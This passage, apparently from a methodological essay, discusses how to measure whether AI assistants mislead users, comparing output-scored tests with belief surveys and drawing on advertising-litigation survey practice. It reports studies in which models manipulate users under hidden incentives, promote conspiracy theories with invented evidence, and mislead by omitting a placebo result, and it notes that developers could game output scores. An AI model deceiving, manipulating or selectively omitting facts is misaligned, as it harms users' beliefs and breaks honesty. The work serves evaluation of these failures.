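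These comparisons are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because the researchers pooled the card group with the AI groups. The tests therefore show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole exercise, but not whether the AI had a larger effect in one of them. The policy questions also differed, with Indians considering farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, and Britons considering private school fees, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Still, the differences are large enough that a developer should not assume a result from American participants will hold in India.

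### Existing detectors compared with belief shifts

The second project tested detectors that other researchers had built. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 turns, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

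In the study's six conditions, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial hidden incentive, or no hidden incentive, and it either did or did not receive a profile of the user. The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. They compared the scores with the absolute belief shift, meaning the number of points a person moved in either direction.

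| What the score measured | Correlation with absolute belief shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (CLAIM, built for courtroom dialogue) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip, built for film dialogue) | −0.022 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation with how much people's beliefs changed, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues describe the detectors as "linguistic classifiers", which may identify manipulative language well but do not predict its effect on people.

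This conclusion is reasonable, but absolute shift is an odd outcome to test it on. It counts someone who moved 20 points towards a harmful belief the same as someone who saw through the advice and moved 20 points away. It also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. In the two conditions without a hidden incentive, honest advice could have moved people a long way, and a perfect manipulation detector would have scored those conversations at zero. A more accurate detector might therefore have predicted absolute shift less well.

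Absolute shift is also above zero even when nobody has been influenced, because people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. If each rating varied randomly around a person's real opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings would differ by about 11 points on average. With a standard deviation of 14, they would differ by almost 16. The average absolute shift in the study was 15.7. All six groups talked to an AI, so none of them shows how much people's answers would have drifted without a conversation.

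Other figures from the study suggest that the net movement was much smaller. The standardised effect was 0.148, which implies an average change of roughly 3 points once movements in opposite directions cancel out, and the median was near zero. These figures may understate the AI's influence, since harmful and prosocial incentives could move people in opposite directions. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

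In a follow-up, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and they moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than the others. Random drift would be as likely to move people away from the objective as towards it, so the gap is good evidence that the agent influenced people who didn't have this help. The result also shows a limit of scoring text alone, since the effect of a manipulative reply depends partly on what else is on the screen.

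### Noise, narrow range and opinions

Even with a better outcome measure, random error would make the correlations look weaker than they are. The standard formula is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the shift)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If it were 0.3 for both the score and the shift, the observed correlation would be only 0.3 times the true one. The persuasiveness rating's 0.137 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.46, which would be quite useful, but the lying score's 0.007 would correspond to only 0.02. With 1,035 conversations, chance could have moved that 0.007 by about 0.06 in either direction, so the true correlation could be a little over 0.2 at most. Noise could therefore be hiding the persuasiveness rating's value as a decent predictor, but it probably isn't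 doing so for the lying score.

A narrow range of outputs would have a similar effect. The main study used one model, and the researchers deliberately avoided extreme or high-stakes harms. If most of the conversations were similarly mild, even accurate scores would have varied too little to predict much. Two of the detectors were also built for very different material. A test developed on film dialogue may miss the tactics of a polite financial assistant, and that would be little evidence of how well a purpose-built test could do.

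Few of the beliefs in either study were clearly true or false, which is a more serious problem for measuring deception. People can reasonably disagree about whether AI can provide emotional support, or whether the government should invest in high-speed rail. The supplements in DeepMind's study had invented strengths and side effects, and none was the right choice. Both studies measured influence, and their results show that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate it. They don't show whether counting false statements is a good way to estimate false beliefs.

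### Predicting the shift from the transcript

Shen and colleagues also had four language models directly predict each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores improved DeepSeek's predictions a little and made almost no difference to the others.

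The researchers contrast these figures with the detectors' near-zero correlations, but the two tasks were different. The models were predicting the direction of the shift as well as its size, and they knew each person's starting rating. That rating alone helps predict the shift, because someone who begins at 95 has much more room to go down than up. The models could also read the user's replies, and a reply like "that makes sense, I'll do it" reveals much about how the user's belief changed. A fairer test would compare the models with a simple formula that uses only the first rating.

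The errors are less encouraging than the correlations. Predicting that no participant's beliefs would change gives an average error of 15.7 points. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, 15.6 for DeepSeek, 15.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. So GPT-4o did slightly better than assuming no change, and the other three did about the same or worse. The models can help pick out conversations that deserve a closer look, but they would be a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

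### Experiments with false beliefs

The best evidence on false beliefs comes from four experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker classified about 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so participants whose belief in a theory increased were nearly always moving away from the truth. The fact-checker also rated the accuracy of the AI's claims.

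Standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to invent evidence, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate arguments. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. This is a point in favour of output scoring, since the model raised belief less when it made fewer false claims.

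But much of that improvement came from conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions. In about 15% of cases, the model never really argued for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those cases. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect on belief, even though false claims had fallen by about three-quarters.

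The researchers also looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment with the highest average accuracy. Belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points with the standard model and by 5.1 points with the one restricted to accurate arguments, about as much as in the average conversation. These conversations may still have contained a few important falsehoods, since a high average can hide them. Even so, they resemble the supplement answer on a larger scale, because mostly accurate claims led people towards a false conclusion.

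In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
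| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Both output scores correctly rank GPT-5.2 as the safest model. The share of false claims puts the other three in the wrong order, since Claude made the fewest false claims of the three but raised belief the most. The share of conversations in which a model tried to promote the theory puts all four in the right order. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the margins of error for the top three overlap, but the comparison suggests that scoring what a model tries to get people to believe may be more useful than counting its false claims.

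The detectors did so badly in the study of everyday advice partly because predicting which of two GPT-4o conversations moved a particular person further is much harder than telling a model that argues for conspiracies from one that mostly refuses. A score may be good enough to compare models and still be nearly useless for estimating how far an individual user was misled.

### When output-scored tests are worth running

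Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) argue in *It's the Thought that Counts* for scoring attempts at persuasion instead of successes. In their test, one language model is asked to persuade another on topics that include conspiracies and incitement, and an automated evaluator checks whether it tried. They found that many models did try. Costello and colleagues, who used the same approach, report that the evaluator's judgments match those of human coders 84% of the time, about as often as human coders match each other.

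A failed attempt to deceive is still a fault. The assistant that lied to the pharmacist deserves no credit for the pharmacist's scepticism, and the same lie might deceive a customer without that training. Akbulut and colleagues argue similarly that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their ability to reason, even when it doesn't change their minds. An output score can also identify the sentence that needs fixing, whereas a belief survey may show only that something went wrong in a long conversation.

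Output-scored tests are also easy to repeat. An automated test can run overnight before each release, while measuring what people believe requires recruiting new participants for every version of a model, in every domain and country that matters. Recruiting them is a larger burden than paying them, and the cost is sometimes exaggerated. At $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, paying the 1,035 participants in the everyday advice study would have cost a little over $4,000, which is trivial for an AI company.

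Some tests, such as whether a model can talk patients out of taking their medicine, should not be run on unsuspecting people. DeepMind's researchers used simulated participants partly so that they could prompt the model to behave more adversarially. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses to simulated participants under explicit steering, compared with 30.3% with real people. So even a measurement of the output can depend heavily on who the model is talking to.

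The strongest reason not to rely on output scores alone is that developers who optimise for them can raise the scores without making users' beliefs more accurate. Training a model to make fewer false claims will probably work, but if the model is also under pressure to sell supplements, an obvious way to do both is to leave out the placebo figure. Customers' beliefs would then be just as wrong as before.

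A better output score could use a judge with access to the full trial report to check whether an answer leaves out anything that would change a reader's conclusion. Such a judge should easily catch the missing placebo group. But almost every answer leaves something out, so the judge would have to distinguish the omissions that mislead people from those that don't. Researchers could identify the misleading ones by randomly assigning people to answers with and without particular facts, and then train or choose the judge that best predicts the resulting errors. They would need to repeat this as models and users changed, but they would not have to survey people about every answer.

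## Asking people what they believe without suggesting the answer

Researchers have to ask people about the supplement to find out whether the supplement answer misled them, but a badly written question can create the belief it was meant to measure. Someone who never wondered how the supplement compares with a placebo may form an opinion only when an interviewer asks. Lawyers have argued over this problem in advertising cases for decades, and Diamond and colleagues' guide for federal judges describes the main ways of dealing with it.

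### The order of the questions

A good questionnaire usually starts with open questions, which people answer in their own words, and then moves to closed questions, which offer a list of answers. An interviewer might first ask "What do you recall being discussed in the advertisement?" and only later ask which companies the advertisement was referring to. Diamond and colleagues say that asking a general question first is unlikely to change the answers to a specific one, but asking the specific question first can change the answers to the general one. In a 1980 case about cigarettes, researchers told people how much tar each brand contained before asking which they preferred, and people preferred the one with less tar.

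Interviewers often follow an open question with a probe, such as "Anything else?" Diamond and colleagues consider a few of these probes fairly harmless, but if an interviewer keeps asking, people may conclude that they haven't yet given the "right" answer. The guide cites the Maalox case as an example. Asking "Why do you say that?" can reveal that someone misunderstood the question, but the reply is weak evidence of what caused a belief, because people can justify an answer without knowing what led them to it.

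The order of the options in a closed question also affects the answers. People tend to choose the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear it. These effects are typically small, but no general formula can correct for them, so researchers should randomise the order.

### Two leading questions and a better one

The standard example of a leading question comes from a survey about a shampoo commercial. In the commercial, the model Cristina Ferrare said that in tests with more than 900 women, Body on Tap got higher ratings than its rivals, including Vidal Sassoon. In fact, the women were split into groups of about 200, and each woman tried only one shampoo. Vidal Sassoon's researchers showed the commercial to a test audience and asked how many "different brands mentioned in the commercial" each of the 900 women had tried. The options ranged from one to five or more, and 95%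 of those who answered chose two or more.

Diamond and colleagues object that four of the five options implied that each woman had tried several brands. The word "different" also implied this, so the question would have been leading even without a list of answers. They would have asked how many brands each woman tried.

A person choosing at random would pick one of those four options 80% of the time, so the 95% is weaker evidence than it looks. If three-quarters of the audience really thought that each woman had tried several brands, and the rest guessed, the result would be 75% + (0.8 × 25%) = 95%. Some people may also have taken their cue from the options, which would inflate the figure further.

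The court did not make this criticism, which comes from the guide. Kaufman (1981), writing for the Second Circuit in *Vidal Sassoon Inc v. Bristol-Myers Company*, relied on the survey in upholding an order against the commercial. The researchers had also asked an open question about what the tests showed, and 62% said that Body on Tap was better. This was good evidence for a second misleading message, since the shampoos' ratings were almost equal once "good" and "very good" were counted along with the top two grades. It was little evidence for the first, because people could think Body on Tap had won while understanding that each woman tried only one shampoo. The researchers asked no open question about how many shampoos each woman tried.

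A court rejected a survey question in a dispute over painkillers. McNeil, which makes Tylenol, had run an advertisement in medical journals that showed a rotting apple under the words "Aspirin and Ibuprofen". American Home Products, which sold the ibuprofen brand Advil, complained that the advertisement made ibuprofen look as hard on the stomach as aspirin. It surveyed doctors and asked which statement best described what the advertisement communicated about how likely the two drugs were to cause gastric ulcers.

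| Option | Share of all doctors surveyed |
|---|---|
| The same | 7% |
| About the same | 39% |
| Somewhat different | 3% |
| Very different | 1% |
| None of the above | 2% |

Most of the remaining doctors had already said, in answer to an earlier question, that they took no such message from the advertisement.

In *American Home Products Corp. v. Johnson & Johnson*, Conner (1987) gave the survey little or no weight, mainly because the list of answers left out what the advertisement literally said. It said that both drugs can irritate the stomach, without comparing how often. He considered "None of the above" a poor substitute because people tend to choose a positive statement. The two "different" options were so obviously wrong that they gave "only the illusion of additional choices". The question also implied that the advertisement had said ibuprofen causes ulcers, which it had not.

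McNeil's own survey was no better. It offered doctors the choices "the same", "different" and "neither", and 52% chose "neither". Conner contrasted this with the 2% who chose the catch-all option in the other survey and concluded that the people who drafted the questions were "more likely knaves than fools".

Conner had good reasons to distrust both surveys, but this contrast is one of the weaker ones. American Home Products had already screened out the 47% of doctors who took no message about similarity. Adding the 2% gives 49%, which is close to McNeil's 52% if McNeil did not screen anyone out. Conner then read the advertisement himself and decided that it did unfairly make the two drugs seem comparable. The rejected survey may therefore have been right about what many doctors thought, although its questions could not show it.

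Seven years earlier, the same companies had been on opposite sides. American Home Products was advertising Maximum Strength Anacin as stronger than "extra strength" products, and McNeil complained that viewers would think this included Extra Strength Tylenol, which had as much pain reliever per tablet. McNeil's researchers asked viewers whether, "based only on what the commercial said", the new Anacin would contain more pain reliever than their usual brand, the same amount, or less. Of 93 Extra Strength Tylenol users, 67% said more. Lasker (1980) accepted the result in *McNeilab, Inc. v. American Home Products Corp*.

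Diamond and colleagues contrast this question with the one Conner rejected. This question asks about a comparison in neutral terms and offers balanced options, one of which is true for Tylenol users. But it has no option for viewers who thought the commercial made no such comparison, so it might not have satisfied Conner completely.

### Agreeing and guessing

Before that question, McNeil's researchers had asked whether the commercial was trying to compare Anacin with the viewer's usual brand. The other side's expert, Benjamin Lipstein, said that yes-or-no questions like this push people towards "yes". Lasker thought this argument "strains credulity", but research cited by Diamond and colleagues suggests that Lipstein's concern was reasonable. Across a number of studies, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, inflates agreement by about 10%. It affects agree/disagree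 and true/false questions as well as yes/no ones.

Asking a control group the same question helps, since its members should be just as inclined to agree with a statement whatever it says. Researchers can also estimate how much this tendency, called acquiescence, inflates agreement by reversing the statement for half the participants. Suppose 55% of one half agree that the supplement works better than a placebo, and 65% of the other half agree that it works no better. If everyone has an opinion, these figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. If acquiescence inflated both figures equally, it added 10 points to each, and the true figures are 45% and 55%.

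A simpler remedy is to put both possibilities in the question. National Law Review's *Three Tips for Asking the Right Questions in Litigation Surveys* (2025) suggests wording such as "Does or does not the commercial communicate or imply that …". The wording is clumsy, but it makes "no" as easy to say as "yes". The article also warns against asking two things at once. For example, "Do you regularly take vitamins to avoid getting sick?" has no accurate answer for someone who takes them for another reason.

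People with no opinion are a harder problem because many will choose an answer anyway. Diamond and colleagues describe three ways to handle them, using the example of an imaginary commercial that mentions a guarantee from a company called Clover.

| Approach | Example | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Was the guarantee for 1 year, 60 days or 30 days? | Too many opinions, because people who didn't notice the guarantee guess |
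| "Don't know" option | The same question, with "or don't you have an opinion?" added | Usually smaller, but some people with an opinion may not bother to give it |
| Full filter | First ask whether people have an opinion on how long the guarantee lasted, and ask about its length only if they do | Too few opinions, because saying "no" avoids further questions |

Showing a "don't know" option commonly increases the share of people who say they don't know by 20% to 25% (apparently percentage points). It has much less effect on how the remaining answers divide. Suppose that without the option, 60 of 100 people say the supplement beats a placebo, which is false, and 40 say it doesn't. If a quarter of each group would choose "don't know" when shown it, 45 and 30 are left. The share of all participants who state the false belief falls from 60% to 45%, but the share among those who give an opinion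 stays at 60%.

A full filter can produce a larger gap between these two percentages. In another survey for McNeil, 39.5% of 295 Extra Strength Tylenol users thought that a bar labelled "extra strength" in an Anacin commercial referred to their brand. Interviewers asked only these people what the commercial said about Anacin compared with their brand, and 81.7% said that Anacin was stronger. That is 32% of everyone surveyed. A reader who saw only the 81.7% figure would get a very different impression of how many users took this message from the commercial.

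National Law Review recommends a "don't know" option for every key question. Diamond and colleagues are less categorical, because the option also lets less motivated people avoid the question. They suggest a pilot test, typically with 25 to 75 people, to find out whether most people have an opinion. If most do, it may be better to leave the option out. Researchers can also tell everyone at the start not to guess, or ask how strongly people hold each opinion. The option seems clearly worth including for the supplement answer, since many readers will never have thought about placebos.

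### Whether closed questions create beliefs or reveal them

Companies accused of misleading advertising tend to argue that closed questions suggest beliefs people didn't already hold. Those suing them reply that open questions miss beliefs that people hold but don't think to mention. A company's position often depends on whether it is suing or being sued. American Home Products attacked McNeil's closed questions in 1980 but relied on a closed question of its own in 1987, when McNeil argued that such questions are suggestive.

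Open and closed questions can both misrepresent what people believe. In one study that Diamond and colleagues cite, researchers asked people what children most need to learn before they grow up. When they offered five options, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves", but only 5% gave that answer unprompted. More than 5% probably valued independent thinking, but fewer than 62% would probably have put it first if they had considered everything else a child might learn. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling one, and people sometimes leave out what seems too obvious to say.

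The Anacin case shows a similar gap. When viewers wrote down everything they remembered about the commercial, 17% of the Extra Strength Tylenol users described a claim to be better than other products, compared with the 67% who chose "more pain reliever" in answer to the closed question. Some of this gap is probably due to memory, because viewers answered the open question about an hour after seeing the commercial and the closed one just after seeing it again.

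Many courts prefer open questions because they are less likely to lead. Diamond and colleagues think the choice between open and closed questions should depend on the purpose. Open questions are better for learning what comes to mind first, and closed ones for choices between clearly defined possibilities. Researchers also have to sort open answers into categories before counting them, which creates disputes. As a rough guide, the share of people who volunteer a false belief probably understates how many hold it, and the share who choose it from a list with no "don't know" option probably overstates it.

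Open questions are less useful when an answer misleads by omission. People misled by the supplement answer have no reason to mention a placebo, because the assistant never did. They would probably say that the supplement adds 20 minutes of sleep, and so would a careful reader. Only a specific question can distinguish the two, but it could lead people towards the truth by hinting at what the assistant left out. Some would realise that they had been told nothing about a placebo and change their minds. A closed question may therefore understate the number of people misled by an omission, whereas defendants usually complain that closed questions overstate it.

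### A questionnaire for the supplement answer

A bad questionnaire might introduce itself as a study of misleading health advice and then ask these questions in this order:

| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| Did the AI say that the supplement is safe and effective? (Yes / No) | It encourages people to say yes, and asks about two things at once |
| How much better than a placebo is the supplement? (Slightly / Somewhat / Much) | Every option is false |
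| What was the main message of the AI's answer? | People have already learned from the first two questions what the researchers want to hear |

A better one would not mention deception or name the company that made the AI. Diamond and colleagues recommend keeping the sponsor and purpose from both participants and interviewers where possible. It could then ask:

1. "What, if anything, did the AI's answer say or suggest about the supplement?" One probe follows: "Anything else?"
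2. "Here is $3. You can keep it or spend it on a week's supply of the supplement."
3. "Suppose 100 people take the supplement, and 100 similar people take an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. Which group would sleep longer, or would they sleep about the same?" The options are the supplement group, the other group, about the same, and don't know. The first three appear in random order.
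4. "How sure are you?" Only people who gave an opinion see this question.
5. "Did the AI's answer say or suggest how the supplement compares with a pill that has no active ingredient, or did it not?" Those who say it did are asked whether the supplement was better, worse or about the same, with "don't know" as a fourth option.

The purchase comes second because question 3 could make people reconsider it. Question 3, which measures belief, comes before question 5, which measures the takeaway, because question 5 draws attention to what the answer left out. Question 5 also includes the literally true response, that the answer made no comparison, as Conner would have wanted.

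Even in this version, people who have just spent $3 on a supplement may be reluctant to say that it doesn't work. With enough participants, researchers could offer the purchase to a random half and check whether it changes the answers to question 3. They should also use the pilot test to see whether people understand "no active ingredient", which is plainer than "placebo" but may still confuse some.

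### How AI experiments ask about beliefs

Experiments on AI persuasion use many different measures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, percent agreement, support for a policy, and how effective people thought a message was. Ratings of effectiveness are particularly weak evidence of belief, since a reader could find a message well written and reject all of it.

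Many recent experiments ask people to rate a statement from 0 to 100. Shen and colleagues, who studied everyday advice from GPT-4o, chose a slider because it can detect small changes and is less likely to leave people stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. A slider does have these advantages, but it doesn't fix a badly worded statement.

The researchers' statements included "Companies generally act in users' best interests" and "Overworking can improve life outcomes". Each favoured the view that a hidden incentive might promote, so acquiescence would tend to raise ratings of that view. This effect would cancel out of the change between the first and second ratings if it raised both equally, but not if ten minutes with a friendly chatbot made people more agreeable in general. Reversing the statement for half the participants would show whether this had happened, with almost no extra work.

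The word "can" is also a problem, because someone whom the AI persuaded that overwork usually ruins lives could still agree that it can improve them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the statements differently, and defend this as realistic because manipulation often targets ambiguous beliefs. This defense is reasonable for a study of influence, but not for a study of deception.

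The middle of the slider is ambiguous too. A person who answers 50 may think the evidence is evenly balanced, may never have thought about the question, or may not understand it. In their experiments on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues describe no separate option for people without an opinion, and they treated a first rating of exactly 50 as neutral. If the AI argued for the upper end of the scale, someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as changing sides, but someone who started at 50 could count only as strengthening a view. For people with no opinion, the result could therefore depend on whether they happened to move the slider slightly off 50 in their first rating.

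Their sleep task also shows how the choice of question limits what a study can find. Participants used the slider to choose between two fictitious supplements, one described as stronger but more likely to leave people groggy. Someone who thought neither would work had no good way to say so. The task measured which supplement the AI could steer people towards, but could not show whether the AI left them believing that a useless supplement worked.

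Some researchers have used better methods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants answered three questions on the same political issue, so the result depended less on any one wording. They also explained their views in their own words. In *Just the Facts*, a study of how AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) first asked an open question about whether people found any conspiracy theory convincing and, if so, which one and why. An AI then turned the answer into a single statement, and people rated how confident they were that it was true.

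In the first of the two experiments, about 55% of the people who reached the open question did not describe a conspiracy belief, and the researchers excluded them. Many of these people would presumably have given ratings anyway if given a list of theories and a slider. Participants could also say whether the AI had summarised their view accurately, and only about 6% said it had not. This method would suit a study of what a chatbot's users already believe. It would work less well for the supplement answer, because people may not put that false belief into words.

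### Whether a first rating changes the second

Many of these experiments ask for the same rating before and after the conversation. In one of the two studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave their belief on a question and then talked to the AI only about that topic. They could easily guess what the researchers wanted to know, and might then change their answer to be helpful or keep it the same to seem consistent. Shen and colleagues tried to reduce such effects by including distractor questions at the start.

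Participants in *Just the Facts* normally described their reasons for believing a theory before they first rated it. To test whether this altered the rating, the study had 137 people rate the theory first. The table compares this group with the standard version and two other variations.

| Version | Average fall in belief after talking to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Rating before giving reasons | 10.3 points |
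| Statement written without the person's specific evidence | 13.3 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |

None of the variations differed detectably from the standard version. The last is the most reassuring, because if openly announcing the AI's aim made little difference, a hint from a slider probably wouldn't make much either. But smaller distortions could easily have gone unnoticed. Costello and colleagues note that each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect.

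In their second experiment, a control group rated a conspiracy theory, talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, and rated the theory again. Belief fell by 1.4 points on average, so rating a belief twice has little effect on it by itself. The control group in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, also rated their beliefs twice, but recorded their own views on the topic in between. This helps separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking the subject over.

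These results don't show whether giving a first rating changes how people respond to the AI, because everyone in both studies gave one. To find out, researchers would have to omit the first rating for a random half of both the test group and the control group, which psychologists call a Solomon four-group design. Suppose that final belief averages 70 in the test group and 60 in the control group among people who gave a first rating, and 75 and 60 among people who didn't. The AI's effect is then 10 points with a first rating and 15 without, so asking for the rating made the measured effect a third smaller.

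Another option is to leave out the first rating. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the questions before the conversation covered people's use of AI, trust in chatbots and general political views. The researchers could then compare people who discussed a policy with people who chatted about travel. But a study without first ratings needs more participants, because it cannot adjust for what each person believed at the start. If first and second ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample size by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.51, so dropping the first rating would roughly double the number of people needed.

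For the supplement answer, that drawback is worth accepting. Asking people beforehand whether the supplement works better than a placebo would alert them to the one fact the assistant leaves out, and some would ask about it. The experiment would then measure how well the answer misleads people who have been given a hint, which most users don't get.

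## Control groups and the net rate

If 46% of the people who read the supplement answer say that the supplement works better than a placebo, the answer didn't necessarily mislead all of them. Some already believed in the supplement, some assume that any product on sale must do something, and some are guessing or reacting to the wording of the question. Diamond and colleagues list similar problems for advertising surveys, where people also expect a commercial to say that its product is better than the competition. In an example from IMS's *Controls in Litigation Surveys*, some people who are shown a picture of an athletic shoe and asked who makes it will say Nike whatever the shoe looks like, because they know that Nike makes athletic shoes.

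A common remedy is to tell people to answer "based on the commercial you just saw". Diamond and colleagues expect this to be only partly successful, because people often can't tell where their impressions came from. Someone who has seen supplement advertisements for years can't easily set those impressions aside and report only what a chatbot added. Asking users whether the answer changed their minds has the same flaw.

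A control group avoids the problem because participants don't have to know where their beliefs came from. Lawyers were slow to adopt control groups. Diamond points out in *Control Foundations* that American trademark and advertising cases depend on a causal question, whether the defendant's conduct is likely to confuse or deceive. The statistician Ronald Fisher had set out the necessary methods in 1935, and medical and agricultural researchers used them routinely. Yet early surveys regularly left out controls, and courts relied on those surveys anyway. Courts now more often treat a missing control as a fatal weakness.

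### The net rate

In Diamond and colleagues' example, 40% of people who see a commercial express a false belief, and so do 8% of people who see the same commercial without the disputed claim. The net rate is the difference:

Net rate = rate in the test group − rate in the control group = 40% − 8% = 32 percentage points

The subtraction works because researchers assign people to the groups at random. The groups should then be alike on average, so old beliefs, guesses and the wording of the question should produce a rate of about 8% in the test group too. The rest of the test group's rate, apart from sampling error, is the effect of the claim.

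The control figure can be large. In *Cytosport, Inc. v. Vital Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Damrell, 2009), the maker of a protein drink called Muscle Milk wanted to stop a competitor from selling one called Muscle Power. This part of the case was about confusing names, not false claims, but the net rate is calculated the same way. Diamond and colleagues report that 51.9% of the test group in one survey seemed confused, but so did 26.5% of the control group. The net rate was 25.4 points, so about half of the apparent confusion had some other cause.

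A net rate is the share of people a message misled minus the share it set right. The 32 points in the first example could mean that the claim misled 32% of people and set nobody right, or that it misled 35% and set 3% right. If it set nobody right, researchers can also work out what share of the people who would not otherwise have given the false answer were misled. In the first example, those people made up 92% of the total, so the share is 32/92, or 35%. In the Muscle Milk survey it is 25.4/73.5, which is also 35%. The two net rates differ by almost 7 points mainly because a smaller share of people in the second survey would otherwise have avoided the false answer.

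For the same reason, a control group does not fully make up for a bad question. Diamond and colleagues note that a leading question cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups, since both groups answer it. But it can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that 40% of the test group and 8% of the control group truly hold the false belief, and that the question pushes half of everyone else into giving the false answer too. The observed rates are then 40% + 30% = 70% and 8% + 46% = 54%, and the net rate is 16 points instead of 32. In general:

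Observed net rate = true net rate × (1 − g)

Here g is the share of people without the belief who give the false answer anyway. Offering a "don't know" option or a filter question lowers g, so both are still useful in a survey with a control group.

### Two net rates for the supplement answer

Suppose researchers randomly divide 900 people into three groups of 300. One group reads the misleading answer, another reads nothing, and the third reads the same answer with the placebo result restored. Everyone then says whether they think the supplement works better than a placebo. The figures below are invented.

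| What people read | Hold the false belief | Net rate of the misleading answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | 138 (46%) | | |
| No answer | 90 (30%) | 16 points | 8.3 to 23.7 |
| Full answer | 54 (18%) | 28 points | 20.9 to 35.1 |

The interval allows for chance differences between the groups. For two groups of n people, with false-belief rates p₁ and p₂, it is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

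For the comparison with no answer, the part under the square root is (0.46 × 0.54)/300 + (0.30 × 0.70)/300 = 0.00153. Its square root is 0.0391, and 1.96 times that is 0.077, so the net rate is 16 points, give or take 7.7. For the comparison with the full answer, the same steps give (0.46 × 0.54)/300 + (0.18 × 0.82)/300 = 0.00132 and a square root of 0.0363, so the net rate is 28 points, give or take 7.1.

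The two net rates measure different causal effects. The 16 points are the effect of reading the assistant's answer instead of nothing, and the 28 points are the effect of leaving out the placebo result. The second figure is larger because the full answer would have reduced the false belief from 30% to 18%. Readers of the misleading answer missed that 12-point reduction, and their rate of false belief also rose by 16 points.

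The assistant's developer and its critics could therefore run the same experiment, report 16 and 28, and both be right. Anyone deciding whether to rewrite the answer needs the 28, while the 16 shows whether chatbots leave the public worse informed about supplements.

The two net rates can even have opposite signs. If only 25% of people had held the false belief after the misleading answer, they would have been better informed than people who read nothing, but the omission would still have misled a net 7% of them. The full answer seems the better baseline for measuring deception, because the assistant had the placebo result, which bore directly on the user's question. But researchers have to decide what counts as a full answer, and one that also mentioned, for instance, that the trial was small might produce a different net rate.

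### Advertisements that exploit existing beliefs

Russo, Metcalf and Stephens made this distinction in *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (1981). They took ten magazine advertisements with claims they could check against the facts, and made a corrected version of each. They tested 82 people from parent-teacher, church and women's organisations in and around Chicago. Each person saw some original advertisements and some corrected ones, and answered questions about others without seeing them.

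Russo and colleagues called an advertisement "incrementally misleading" if people who saw it were more likely to hold the false belief than people who didn't. They called it "exploitively misleading" if it did not increase the false belief, but people who saw a corrected version were less likely to hold the belief.

| Product and false belief | No advertisement | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
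| Dole bananas: a banana has fewer than 100 calories | 44% | 92% | 20% |
| Carlton cigarettes: the brand second lowest in tar has more than 1 mg | 94% | 92% | 40% |
| Nature Valley granola bars: a bar provides more than 5% of the daily allowance of key nutrients, on average | 87% | 82% | 56% |

The banana advertisement gave the calories in a small banana (85) instead of a medium one (101), and belief in the lower figure rose sharply. The Carlton advertisement is closer to the supplement answer. It listed several competing brands with 5 to 12 mg of tar but left out those with the least, including one with 1 mg. Nearly everyone already thought that Carlton's closest competitor had more tar than it did, so a comparison with people who saw no advertisement would have revealed no problem. The corrected version, which listed the lowest-tar brands, reduced the false belief by 52 points.

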